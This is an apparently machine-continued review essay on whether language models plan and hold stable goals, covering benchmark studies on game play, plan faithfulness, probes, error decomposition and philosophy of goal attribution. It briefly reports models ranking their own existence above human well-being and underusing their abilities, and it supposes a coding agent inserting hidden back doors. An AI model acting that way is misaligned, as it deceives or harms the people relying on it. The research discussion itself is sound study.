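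Accuracy fell in most of the games when the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Even with the most informative records, accuracy was 80% to 91% in the request game and under 3% in a game about dividing a sum. The models could therefore carry out a given number of rounds more reliably than they could work out how many were needed. The study measures whether reasoning and action agree, but doesn't test whether the reasoning caused the action.

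Models did much worse on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them run code. The best result on a first attempt was 30%, by GPT-5-Thinking with a prompt that demonstrated a search method. It solved 8% when the prompt only stated the rules. Its best score rose to 68% when it was allowed up to three more attempts and given feedback and the length of the shortest solution.

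Many failures came from illegal moves, which suggests the models had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling therefore tried a version in which the model picked one move per call from a list of legal moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

They interpret this as a failure to plan even when the model is given the legal moves. But the change also removed any plan the model had made in the previous call, because it saw only the current board, the legal moves and its last move. A planner that always finds a shortest solution would still get closer with each move, but one that finds a different workable solution each time could keep returning to earlier positions. Passing the model's earlier plan back to it would show how much of the failure comes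 from losing the plan.

| Study | Written reasoning | Newest models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | None in the main test | GPT-5.4 | Path-finding up to seven steps |
| Schepanowski and Ling | Allowed, but not carried over in the one-move version | GPT-5-Thinking | 30% of puzzles at the first attempt, none in the one-move version |
| Chen and colleagues | Full traces | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Kimi-K2-Thinking | Choices depend mostly on the next move |
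| Zhang and Sarkar | Allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stated and acted depth agree up to level 10 |

Differences between model generations may explain part of the contrast, since Zhang and Sarkar tested the newest models and found the best agreement. The tasks also differ, probably more than the models do. Level-*k* reasoning and the written backward trace in the star graphs each form a single chain whose last entry is the answer. In four-in-a-row, a model has to compare several branches and carry a result from deep in one of them back to the first move. The 8-puzzle adds a board that changes with every step. A useful experiment would run the same models on chains and on branching trees of equal depth.

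None of these studies include the strongest models of October 2026. The 8-puzzle scores are the most likely to be out of date, because they measure success directly and come from the oldest models. A newer model might win more often at four-in-a-row but still choose moves by the myopic rule with better features, so a higher score alone wouldn't overturn the four-in-a-row result.

### When software holds a model to its plan

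Agents that browse the web or repair code often declare a plan before they act. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared these plans with what the agents then did. They tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks, and software repairs.

In one condition, the agent wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, with the plan in its prompt but nothing to enforce it. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even if it took other actions in between. Oota and colleagues report that 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks were faithful, although their detailed results include a rate of 12% for Gemma on software repairs. On the remaining benchmark, WebArena, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer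 plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human annotators on a sample of 100 runs (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35, so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

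Departing from a plan isn't evidence against planning either. An agent that finds the cupboard empty should revise its plan, and a planner that searches again after each observation will often abandon its first idea. The low figures do mean that a declared plan can't be used to predict the agent's actions, particularly when the plan is long.

In the other condition, software enforced the plan. One version broke the task into subgoals and assigned them in order. Another, called Search, had the model produce several plans, carried out each separately and used a judge to pick the best result. DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with Search. Its success rate on software repairs rose from 36% to 44% with subgoals.

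Search also gets several attempts at each task, which accounts for much of its advantage. When Oota and colleagues gave the subgoal version three retries on the household tasks, it succeeded 96% of the time with DeepSeek. Another language model's ratings of the written plans' quality had almost no relation to success.

An agent like this, taken as a whole, fits the planner description by design, because the program generates alternatives and compares their results. The language model inside it may not fit that description. Someone who wants to predict the system's behavior should examine what the judge rewards, and test it again if a developer removes the search or replaces the judge.

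### A fixed lookahead with an error rate

A simple planner model for all these cases would give each language model a search depth and an error rate. Guo (2026) proposes such a model in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, for designing auctions and other rules for interactions between AI agents. Guo treats an agent as rational up to an effective lookahead *k*\*, with a violation rate ε for departures from that standard. Guo argues that if agents can't reason far ahead, a designer should choose rules under which honesty is obviously the best policy.

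Guo estimated the rate ε from 500 game instances, with *k*\* equal to 2 for every model. ε was 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.157 for GPT-4, 0.207 for Llama-3-70B and 0.220 for Mixtral-8x22B. All four models are old, and Guo expects the values to change with new versions.

Four-in-a-row gives this proposal some support. A short lookahead with occasional errors describes the moves better than a deep search does, however much search the traces contain. But the best lookahead in this game is 1, counting each player's move separately, so a value of 2 from other games and other models doesn't apply here. In the three cases where γ stayed above zero with the general features, the influence of deeper moves fades with depth rather than stopping at a fixed depth. With γ = 0.44, a board two moves beyond the candidate has a weight of 0.44², or about 0.19.

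The proposal also leaves out breadth, the one measure of search that predicted winning. An agent that looks one move ahead and considers every legal move will find the best-looking move unless it makes an error. A language model can miss that move because it never proposed it. Such a miss would count towards ε, even though the model didn't make a mistake in comparing options. The distinction matters for prediction because adding the missing move to the prompt might correct a failure to propose it, but not a mistake in comparing it with other moves.

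There is also little reason to expect each model to have a single *k*\*. Zhang and Sarkar's models followed chains of up to ten rounds when the prompt gave the opponent's level, while GPT-5.4 reached seven steps of path-finding with no written reasoning. The lookahead depends on the model, the task, the prompt and how much reasoning is allowed, so an observer has to estimate it again when any of these changes.

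Four-in-a-row positions with a fork would be a good test of whether language models choose moves as planners do. In these positions, the move that looks best lets the opponent create two threats at once, and the player can block only one. A player with a lookahead of 1 should make that move, while a player with a lookahead of 2 should see both threats on the board after the opponent's reply and avoid it. Researchers could fit the lookahead, the choice of candidate moves and the error rate on ordinary positions, then use those fixed values to predict moves in the fork positions. Listing the safe move in the prompt for half of the positions would separate agents that failed to consider it from agents that considered it and still preferred the move that allows the fork.

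## Whether a language model agent has one stable goal to attribute

A planner model uses a search depth and an error rate to describe how an agent chooses, but it also needs a reward function that stays the same when the situation changes. An observer who needs a new reward function for every layout, prompt or task length can't predict what the agent will do next.

Language models complicate the requirement of one stable goal because they usually receive their goal in the prompt. If an agent sorts files when told to sort them and deletes files when told to delete them, the single rule "do what the prompt asks" covers both. A fair test therefore keeps the instruction fixed and changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the orientation of a map.

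### Mirrored grids and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose activations outside researchers can read. They gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model picked one move at a time and received the updated grid after each. The researchers generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares a side, ranging from fully open to mazes without loops. They ran the agent ten times on each grid and used A-star search to find the optimal moves.

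The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the mazes. Either a planner with limited search or a simple heuristic would show this decline. On an open grid, every move that brings the agent closer to the goal is optimal, so a policy that only compares the agent's coordinates with the goal's would also score 100%. In a maze corridor, choosing at random between the two open directions would be right half the time, so 66.6% is less impressive than it may seem.

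Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated and transposed each grid, and separately swapped the agent's starting square with the goal. The shortest route stays the same length in all four cases. Across the 300 grids, none of the changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's accuracy or success rate. This is evidence against habits such as "move right", which would fail on a mirrored map, but not against a heuristic that steers towards the letter G, because its moves would change with the map.

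Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The prompt named only the goal as the agent's objective, and a planner with that objective would also have fetched the key.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Those moves made up only about 2% of all its moves, so the bias towards the key is weak, but a planner that computes only the shortest route to the goal should not have it.

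Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction doesn't always suppress this association. Alternatively, the model may have misapplied advice in the prompt, which described how keys work even when the grid had no door and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt describes as useless would help to distinguish these explanations.

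In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a key on it. The agent took the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a second goal than the detours are, because both paths are optimal and a planner may break ties in any way. The researchers also ran the same grids without the key but didn't report how often the agent then took that path, so part of the 67.3% could be a preference for the path itself. The agent succeeded 71.4% of the time with the key present and 75.5% without it, but that difference is within sampling error for 100 pairs of runs.

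An observer could repair the planner model by adding a small reward for keys. The repaired model would then predict that the agent takes short detours for a key more often than long ones. If the detours instead come from a learned association with the word "key", their frequency might depend on how the prompt describes the object and hardly at all on the length of the detour.

All of these grids were fully visible to the agent. In trial runs with fog, which lifted only within three squares of the agent, GPT-OSS-20B doubled back without need, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except walking into walls. Both wrote almost only about the next step and ignored their earlier moves. These failures look like a lack of skill rather than a different goal, but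 they limit the attribution to situations where the agent can see everything.

### Maps and plans in the activations

A wrong move can result from a wrong belief about the map. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the model's representation of the grid from its activations. Each probe took the activations and a pair of coordinates and predicted what was on that square. A small neural network probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear probe stayed below 40%.

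The decoded maps show the goal's location only roughly. According to the paper's accompanying slides, the probe correctly labelled 87% of goal squares in the largest grids, but only 7% of the squares it labelled "goal" were the goal, so it marked about a dozen squares per grid. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal.

The activations changed while the model reasoned. The first three rows of this table come from map probes. The others come from a second kind of probe, used to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once.

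| Decoded from the activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Goal squares found | 83% | 56% |
| Agent squares found | 85% | 55% |
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad view of the grid to the choice of the next move. That would fit language models' short-sighted choices in four-in-a-row. The 7.3% is weak evidence of a long plan. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but routes contain straight stretches, so a probe that repeats one likely direction would do considerably better.

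They also compared the agent's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This result is the strongest support for modelling the agent as a planner with the stated goal, because it explains mistakes without adding another goal.

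However, there is no comparison with maps decoded from other grids, so we don't know how many of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would be optimal on an unrelated map. The number could be large, because in open areas two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The reverse comparison also raises a problem for this interpretation. Depending on grid size, between 61.1% and 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were optimal on the real grid. If the agent acted on the map that the probe decodes, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Overall, it predicted them slightly worse, possibly because the probe's output is blurred.

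An intervention gave little support for a causal role. The researchers took activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place and copied them into the original run. Copying one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers always changed it, but when the copied activations are those for the grid itself, this is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. In the Sokoban networks, by contrast, editing a few squares of the decoded plan redirected the agent.

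### Separating inability from lack of pursuit

An agent that builds a poor tower may be unable to build a better one, or may not be making full use of its abilities. A measure based on success alone can't tell these apart, and neither can maximum entropy goal-directedness. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues therefore compare a model with what it could achieve if it used its own capabilities fully:

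GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the agent's average return, *R*₀ is the return from random actions, and *R*\* is the best return possible at the agent's level of capability. Suppose a model has to stack two of four blocks into the tallest possible tower. Random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 16.8 cm, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model with poor measuring skill would still score 1 if its towers were as tall on average as that skill allowed.

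To estimate *R*\*, the researchers test each skill separately. In the tower task, the skill is measuring. Every measurement has a random error of about 10%, and the model may repeat it as often as it likes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. Simulate the tower task by adding errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks.
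3. Pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights, and add up their true heights.

The assumed planner therefore makes the best choice given its imperfect view of the world. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

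Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, in March and April 2025. Most performed worse than their capabilities allowed, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have. Longer prompts didn't explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

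The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was mostly the same for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests a fairly stable trait. But the trait is how much of its ability a model applies to a task, which doesn't require the model to have a goal of its own.

A low score might also mean that the model pursues another goal alongside the assigned one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A planner that maximizes tower height minus a small penalty for each measurement would stop measuring early. It would also measure less in the tower task than in the estimation task, because in the tower task a more exact measurement helps only if it changes which blocks the planner picks. Observers could test this explanation by telling the model that measurements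 carry no penalty, or a penalty of one centimetre each, and checking whether it measures less when there is a penalty.

In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, encouragement to "really go for it" improved the towers, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of its capabilities. A planner model with the stated goal as its only reward can't explain either prompt's effect, since neither prompt changes the task or Gemini's skills.

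### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If an agent pursues one wrong goal, it should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether the failures of language models look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They run a model many times on the same question and divide its average error into two parts:

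error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. The method needs only a correct answer for comparison and doesn't assume a planner or a reward function.

In one version of the calculation for multiple-choice questions, each answer is a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the squared differences are added up. In these invented examples, a model answers one question ten times, and the correct answer is A.

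| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the rest of the error is variance.

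Hägele and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They tested the models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs scored by unit tests, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was more incoherent, even though its accuracy was about the same. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged.

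Larger models were not consistently more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew, they became more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results there were noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimiser as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

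Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they note that their tasks had well-specified targets, and they expect bias to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing. This was the case for the CoinRun agent, which reliably ran past the coin.

Error-incoherence can also be high when all of a model's mistakes are identical. In the last row of the table, it is 90% because the mistakes are rare. A coding agent that inserted the same back door in one run out of ten would get the same score, and an operator would be wrong to treat its behaviour as accidental. When a model makes only one kind of mistake, this version of the measure equals the share of correct answers, so it rises as the model improves. The logarithmic version used for the main results has a similar property when each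 answer is a single letter.

This could explain part of the trend on the hardest questions, where accuracy improved fastest with size. It can't explain the effect of reasoning length, because longer reasoning went with lower or equal accuracy. The trend on easy questions also goes in the opposite direction, though errors in the answer key may contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model that keeps giving the right answer is scored as consistently wrong.

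Varying outcomes also don't imply varying goals. A planner with a random search budget, like that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, can fail differently on each run while always aiming for the same gem. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a goal. The decomposition measures how repeatable a model's failures are. This is useful to an operator, who can often fix a varying failure by running the model again. But identifying a goal requires tasks in which different goals lead to different outcomes.

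### Recovering a reward function from a less toxic model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small language models, Pythia 70M and 410M, after training them with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text. Because they had built the training reward, they could compare it with the one they recovered.

Their method treats the trained model as an expert whose outputs deserve a higher reward than the original model's. It computes a reward for each text as a weighted sum of a language model's activations. It then adjusts the weights until non-toxic texts from the trained model score higher than toxic texts from the original one, with a double penalty for each pair in the wrong order.

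The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the original models with these rewards, the results were about as good as with the true reward. The smaller model's rate of toxic completions on one benchmark fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward.

However, the method receives texts that people or a classifier have already sorted by toxicity, so it could learn to recognise toxic text whatever the trained model's goal. The larger model's results give some reason to suspect this. Training lowered its rate of toxic completions only from 23.7% to 22.2%, which made it a poor example of an expert, yet its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's.

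The results also illustrate that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Saving the reward function after each of 60 rounds of training produced eight versions that classified text about equally well. Some gave large penalties for toxicity and others gave large bonuses for its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose among the versions. But it also means that the size of the reward for any one sentence reveals very little about what the model pursues.

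### Trade-offs that shift with the prompt

A single reward may also be the wrong form. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fit a model with several competing values, which psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of a reply *u* is proportional to exp(α*U*(*u*)), where

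*U* = ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · presentation

Information is how well the reply conveys the true rating, and kindness is how high a rating the listener will infer from it. Presentation is how well the reply makes the speaker appear to balance honesty and kindness in a chosen proportion. This model is the Boltzmann-rational planner applied to a single choice, with α in place of β.

Suppose "terrible" scores −0.2 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.2 and 2.0. If we ignore presentation and the other six replies, a speaker with α = 3 and weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness says "terrible" 80% of the time. Swapping the weights lowers this to 31%.

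Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with and without extra reasoning. The versions that reasoned gave more weight to information than to kindness. Telling a model to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, moved the weights in the expected direction. People also shift their weights when given such instructions, but the models shifted more.

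The claim "this model values honesty over kindness" may hold under one system prompt and fail under another, so the fitted weights describe the model together with its prompt. The way the model responds to instructions carries over between prompts, and an observer can predict it.

The fit has passed only an easy test. On responses not used for fitting, the model's squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. A harder test would compare the model with a table that attributes no values to the agent and only records how often each reply goes with each star rating.

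### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim, that large language models have coherent value systems that nobody intended them to acquire. Their evidence comes from asking 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They drew the pairs from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot".

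The researchers then fit a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model prefers *x* 76% of the time. This is a model of choice between described outcomes. It contains no actions and no environment, so it assumes no planner.

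The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. One check is for cycles, which are circular preferences that no set of scores can fit. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also report disturbing preferences in the fitted utilities, including cases in which a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

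However, a simple rule can also produce coherent choices. A network that scored each description by how pleasant its wording sounds, and picked the higher score, would never produce a preference cycle. The fit therefore supports the claim that one ranking predicts a model's answers to this question. We would need separate evidence that the same ranking predicts what the model does as an agent with tools and a task, and even that wouldn't settle whether the model wants anything.

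A more practical objection is that the method can hide how much a model's answers depend on the order of the options. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and pool the answers to remove this bias. A model that always answers "A" then ends up at 50% for every pair, which the formula fits perfectly with 500 equal utilities. A model that picks *x* every time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second ends up at 70%, which is not its rate in either order. The problem should be smaller for larger models, which answered more consistently when the researchers varied how they presented the same comparison.

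Swapping the options is also a milder change than those that moved the weights in the politeness experiments. A stricter test would fit the utilities under one system prompt and use them to predict choices under others, such as those that make the model a nurse, a stockbroker or a coding tool. The observer can attribute the ranking of the 500 outcomes to the model if it stays the same across these prompts. If each role needs its own ranking, the observer has measured how the model plays each role and has to name the role whenever attributing a preference.

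## What a goal attribution says when there is no planning algorithm

The sidestep rule on the two-row grid reaches the right end on every passable layout, but it doesn't compare routes. Someone who says that it "is pursuing" the right end has noticed a real regularity, though the statement is false if it means that the rule plans. Whether the regularity amounts to a goal depends on what a goal is. Philosophers and psychologists disagreed about this long before anyone trained a game agent, and their answers require different evidence.

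### Goals as patterns that help prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. With the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. With the design stance, the observer assumes the system will work as its maker intended. With the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program can't trace the currents in its chips, but can often guess its next move by assuming it wants to win.

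For Dennett, the program has the goal of winning, in the same sense that anything has a goal, if attributing that goal predicts its behaviour well and with far less computation than the alternatives. He thinks there is no further question of whether it "really" wants to win. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in a set of data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item.

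The best argument for this view is that people already attribute goals to each other this way. They conclude that a neighbour wants to catch the bus without inspecting her brain, and a surprising discovery about her neurons wouldn't show that she didn't want to. By the same standard, an observer can test a goal attribution to a network without access to its weights.

One objection is that the usefulness of attributing a goal depends on the observer. A programmer who knows the sidestep rule can predict every move from its few clauses, so the goal adds nothing for her. Dennett replied that a pattern can exist even if an observer doesn't need it to make predictions. He imagined Martians who can predict people particle by particle. When a stockbroker places an order, they foresee every movement of his fingers, but they miss that many other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

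The reply gives a reason to think the pattern is real but doesn't specify the situations in which it holds. For example, "it takes a shortest route to the right end" is true of the sidestep rule on two-row grids but false in a maze with dead ends. Under Dennett's view, anyone attributing a goal therefore needs to state which situations the attribution covers and which rival description it beats.

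### What "as if" attributions permit

Several researchers have tried to define exactly when a system behaves as if it had a goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by the probabilities of its actions after any history of inputs. They imagine an environment that responds to these actions and sometimes produces an event called success. The environment represents the system's beliefs, and success represents its goal. An observer may attribute both to the system if its policy maximises the chance that success happens at least once. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because an agent can have false beliefs.

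This definition excludes very little. McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. They construct it so that any departure from the policy makes success impossible. The rightward heuristic, for example, is perfectly rational for an agent that believes a single move in any other direction will permanently ruin its chances. The arbitrary part is now in the agent's beliefs, rather than in the planner or the reward function as it was for the degenerate planner-reward pairs.

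McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet separate productive attributions from idle ones, although that distinction was central for Dennett. They suspect that a way to draw it will come from bounded rationality.

Limits on an agent change which policies count as rational. Suppose a driver gets home only by going straight at one junction and turning at the next, but the junctions look identical and she can't remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns or always goes straight, she never gets home. If she goes straight with probability *p* each time, she gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a problem of this kind to show that a random policy can be the only optimal one among policies without memory, though never among all policies. Langosco and colleagues' game agents have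 no memory and draw their moves at random, so randomness in their behaviour doesn't prove that they lack a goal.

The framework also shows how much an attributed belief depends on the attributed goal. Suppose an agent needs only one success. Its first move has a 90% chance of succeeding, but the agent can't see the result. If the first move succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B would bring one. Choosing A leaves the chance of at least one success at 90%, while choosing B raises it to 100%, so the agent should choose B. An observer who assumed that the agent wants the second move to succeed would wrongly infer from this choice that the agent thinks the first move failed.

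### A table that plays perfectly

Ned Block argued against purely behavioural views of intelligence in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

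The same argument works on the two-row grid. The agent can stand on any of 20 squares, and each of the other 19 can be open or walled, which gives about 10.5 million combinations. A programmer could run the right-end planner on every combination and store its first move in a table. The table would then choose the same moves as the planner without searching. On Dennett's view, the table has the same goal as the planner. On Block's view, the planning happened in the programmer's computer, and the table only replays the results.

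Such tables would be impossibly large for any interesting task, because no network can store a separate move for every image that a game might generate. An agent that plays well on unlimited new levels must therefore compute its moves, but it could do so with a short rule like the sidestep rule.

Another reply is that the planner and the table do eventually behave differently. If someone adds a third row to the grid, the planner needs only the new map, while the table has no entries for the new row. A defender of Dennett can then say that the mechanism matters because it is evidence of how far the predictions will extend. This may be all that matters to an operator, but the views still conflict over whether the table should be said to have a goal on the original grid.

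In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add a condition on what happens inside the system. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent may not see the full state.) The observer assigns each of the system's internal states a belief, which is a set of probabilities over hidden states. When an input changes the system's internal state, the assigned belief must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The system's action must also be optimal given that belief and the attributed reward.

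A table of best moves can also pass this test. If each image reveals the full state of the game, the latest image can serve as the internal state, and the matching belief is certainty about the game state it shows. Passing the test therefore shows that an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, but not that the system compares possible futures. The test is also too strict for most trained networks, because Biehl and Virgo require exact belief updating and optimal actions.

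### Goals that the network represents

Other accounts count something as a goal only if the system represents it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have proposed for an internal state to represent part of the world. The state should:

- carry information about that part of the world
- affect what the system does
- take part in recognisable reasoning
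- share the structure of what it represents
- result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training

They argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes predicted the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

The cheese-tracking channels in the maze agent meet at least the conditions about information and effects, since editing them redirects the mouse. But the network also has to carry information about walls, which affects the route just as much, and walls are not the agent's goal. A goal plays a different role in the computation, because changing the represented destination should make the agent find its way to the new one from anywhere and around any obstacle. The maze agent meets this standard only partly, because the edits worked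 less well on squares far from its usual route.

Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act, in addition to representations. They find the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive. Whether a model has them depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting some goal.

The main objection is that a system may not need to represent its goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An observer could not tell from its internal states alone that it is looking for cheese. They also cite a study of real mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, and they interpret it as showing that the mice did not need an explicit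 representation of the goal to reach it. A probe could therefore fail to find a representation of the goal even in an animal that reliably reaches it.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists who study animal learning have a criterion for goal-directed action that doesn't require a theory of representation or a look inside the brain. In Anthony Dickinson's research on rats, an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the value of its outcome and the fact that the action produces that outcome. Otherwise it is a habit, triggered by the situation.

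The test for value is called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed it pellets away from the lever and make it ill, so that it no longer wants them. Finally they return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing has become unpleasant. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, it must have combined the knowledge that the lever produces pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. Dickinson's "Actions and Habits" (1985) describes rats that passed this test after a little training but kept pressing after a lot of it.

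The other test leaves the pellets as attractive as before but breaks their link with the lever, for example by delivering them just as often when the rat doesn't press. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing.

Abel and Ho (2026) explain why such tests are informative in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. In their account, a goal combines with whatever else an agent knows, so new knowledge should change the agent's behaviour at once. They consider this "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior".

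A network with frozen weights can't learn between the stages as a rat does. News about an outcome can reach it only through its inputs or its memory, so the matching test depends on the network:

- *A language model agent.* The prompt can announce that an outcome is now worthless or harmful, while the rest of the task stays the same. A control prompt of equal length should make the same announcement about an irrelevant object.
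- *A game network without memory.* The experimenter can combine the outcome with something the network already avoids. To devalue the right end of a level, for instance, the experimenter could cover it with lava that is visible from a distance. An agent that is heading for the right end because of its value should turn away early. A heuristic may carry on until the lava is close enough to trigger a reaction.
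- *A network that the experimenter may retrain.* A copy can receive a penalty for touching the outcome in short episodes that begin right beside it. After freezing the weights again, the experimenter tests whether the copy still sets off towards the outcome from far away. Because the same weights control many situations, another copy should receive equal retraining with an unrelated object.

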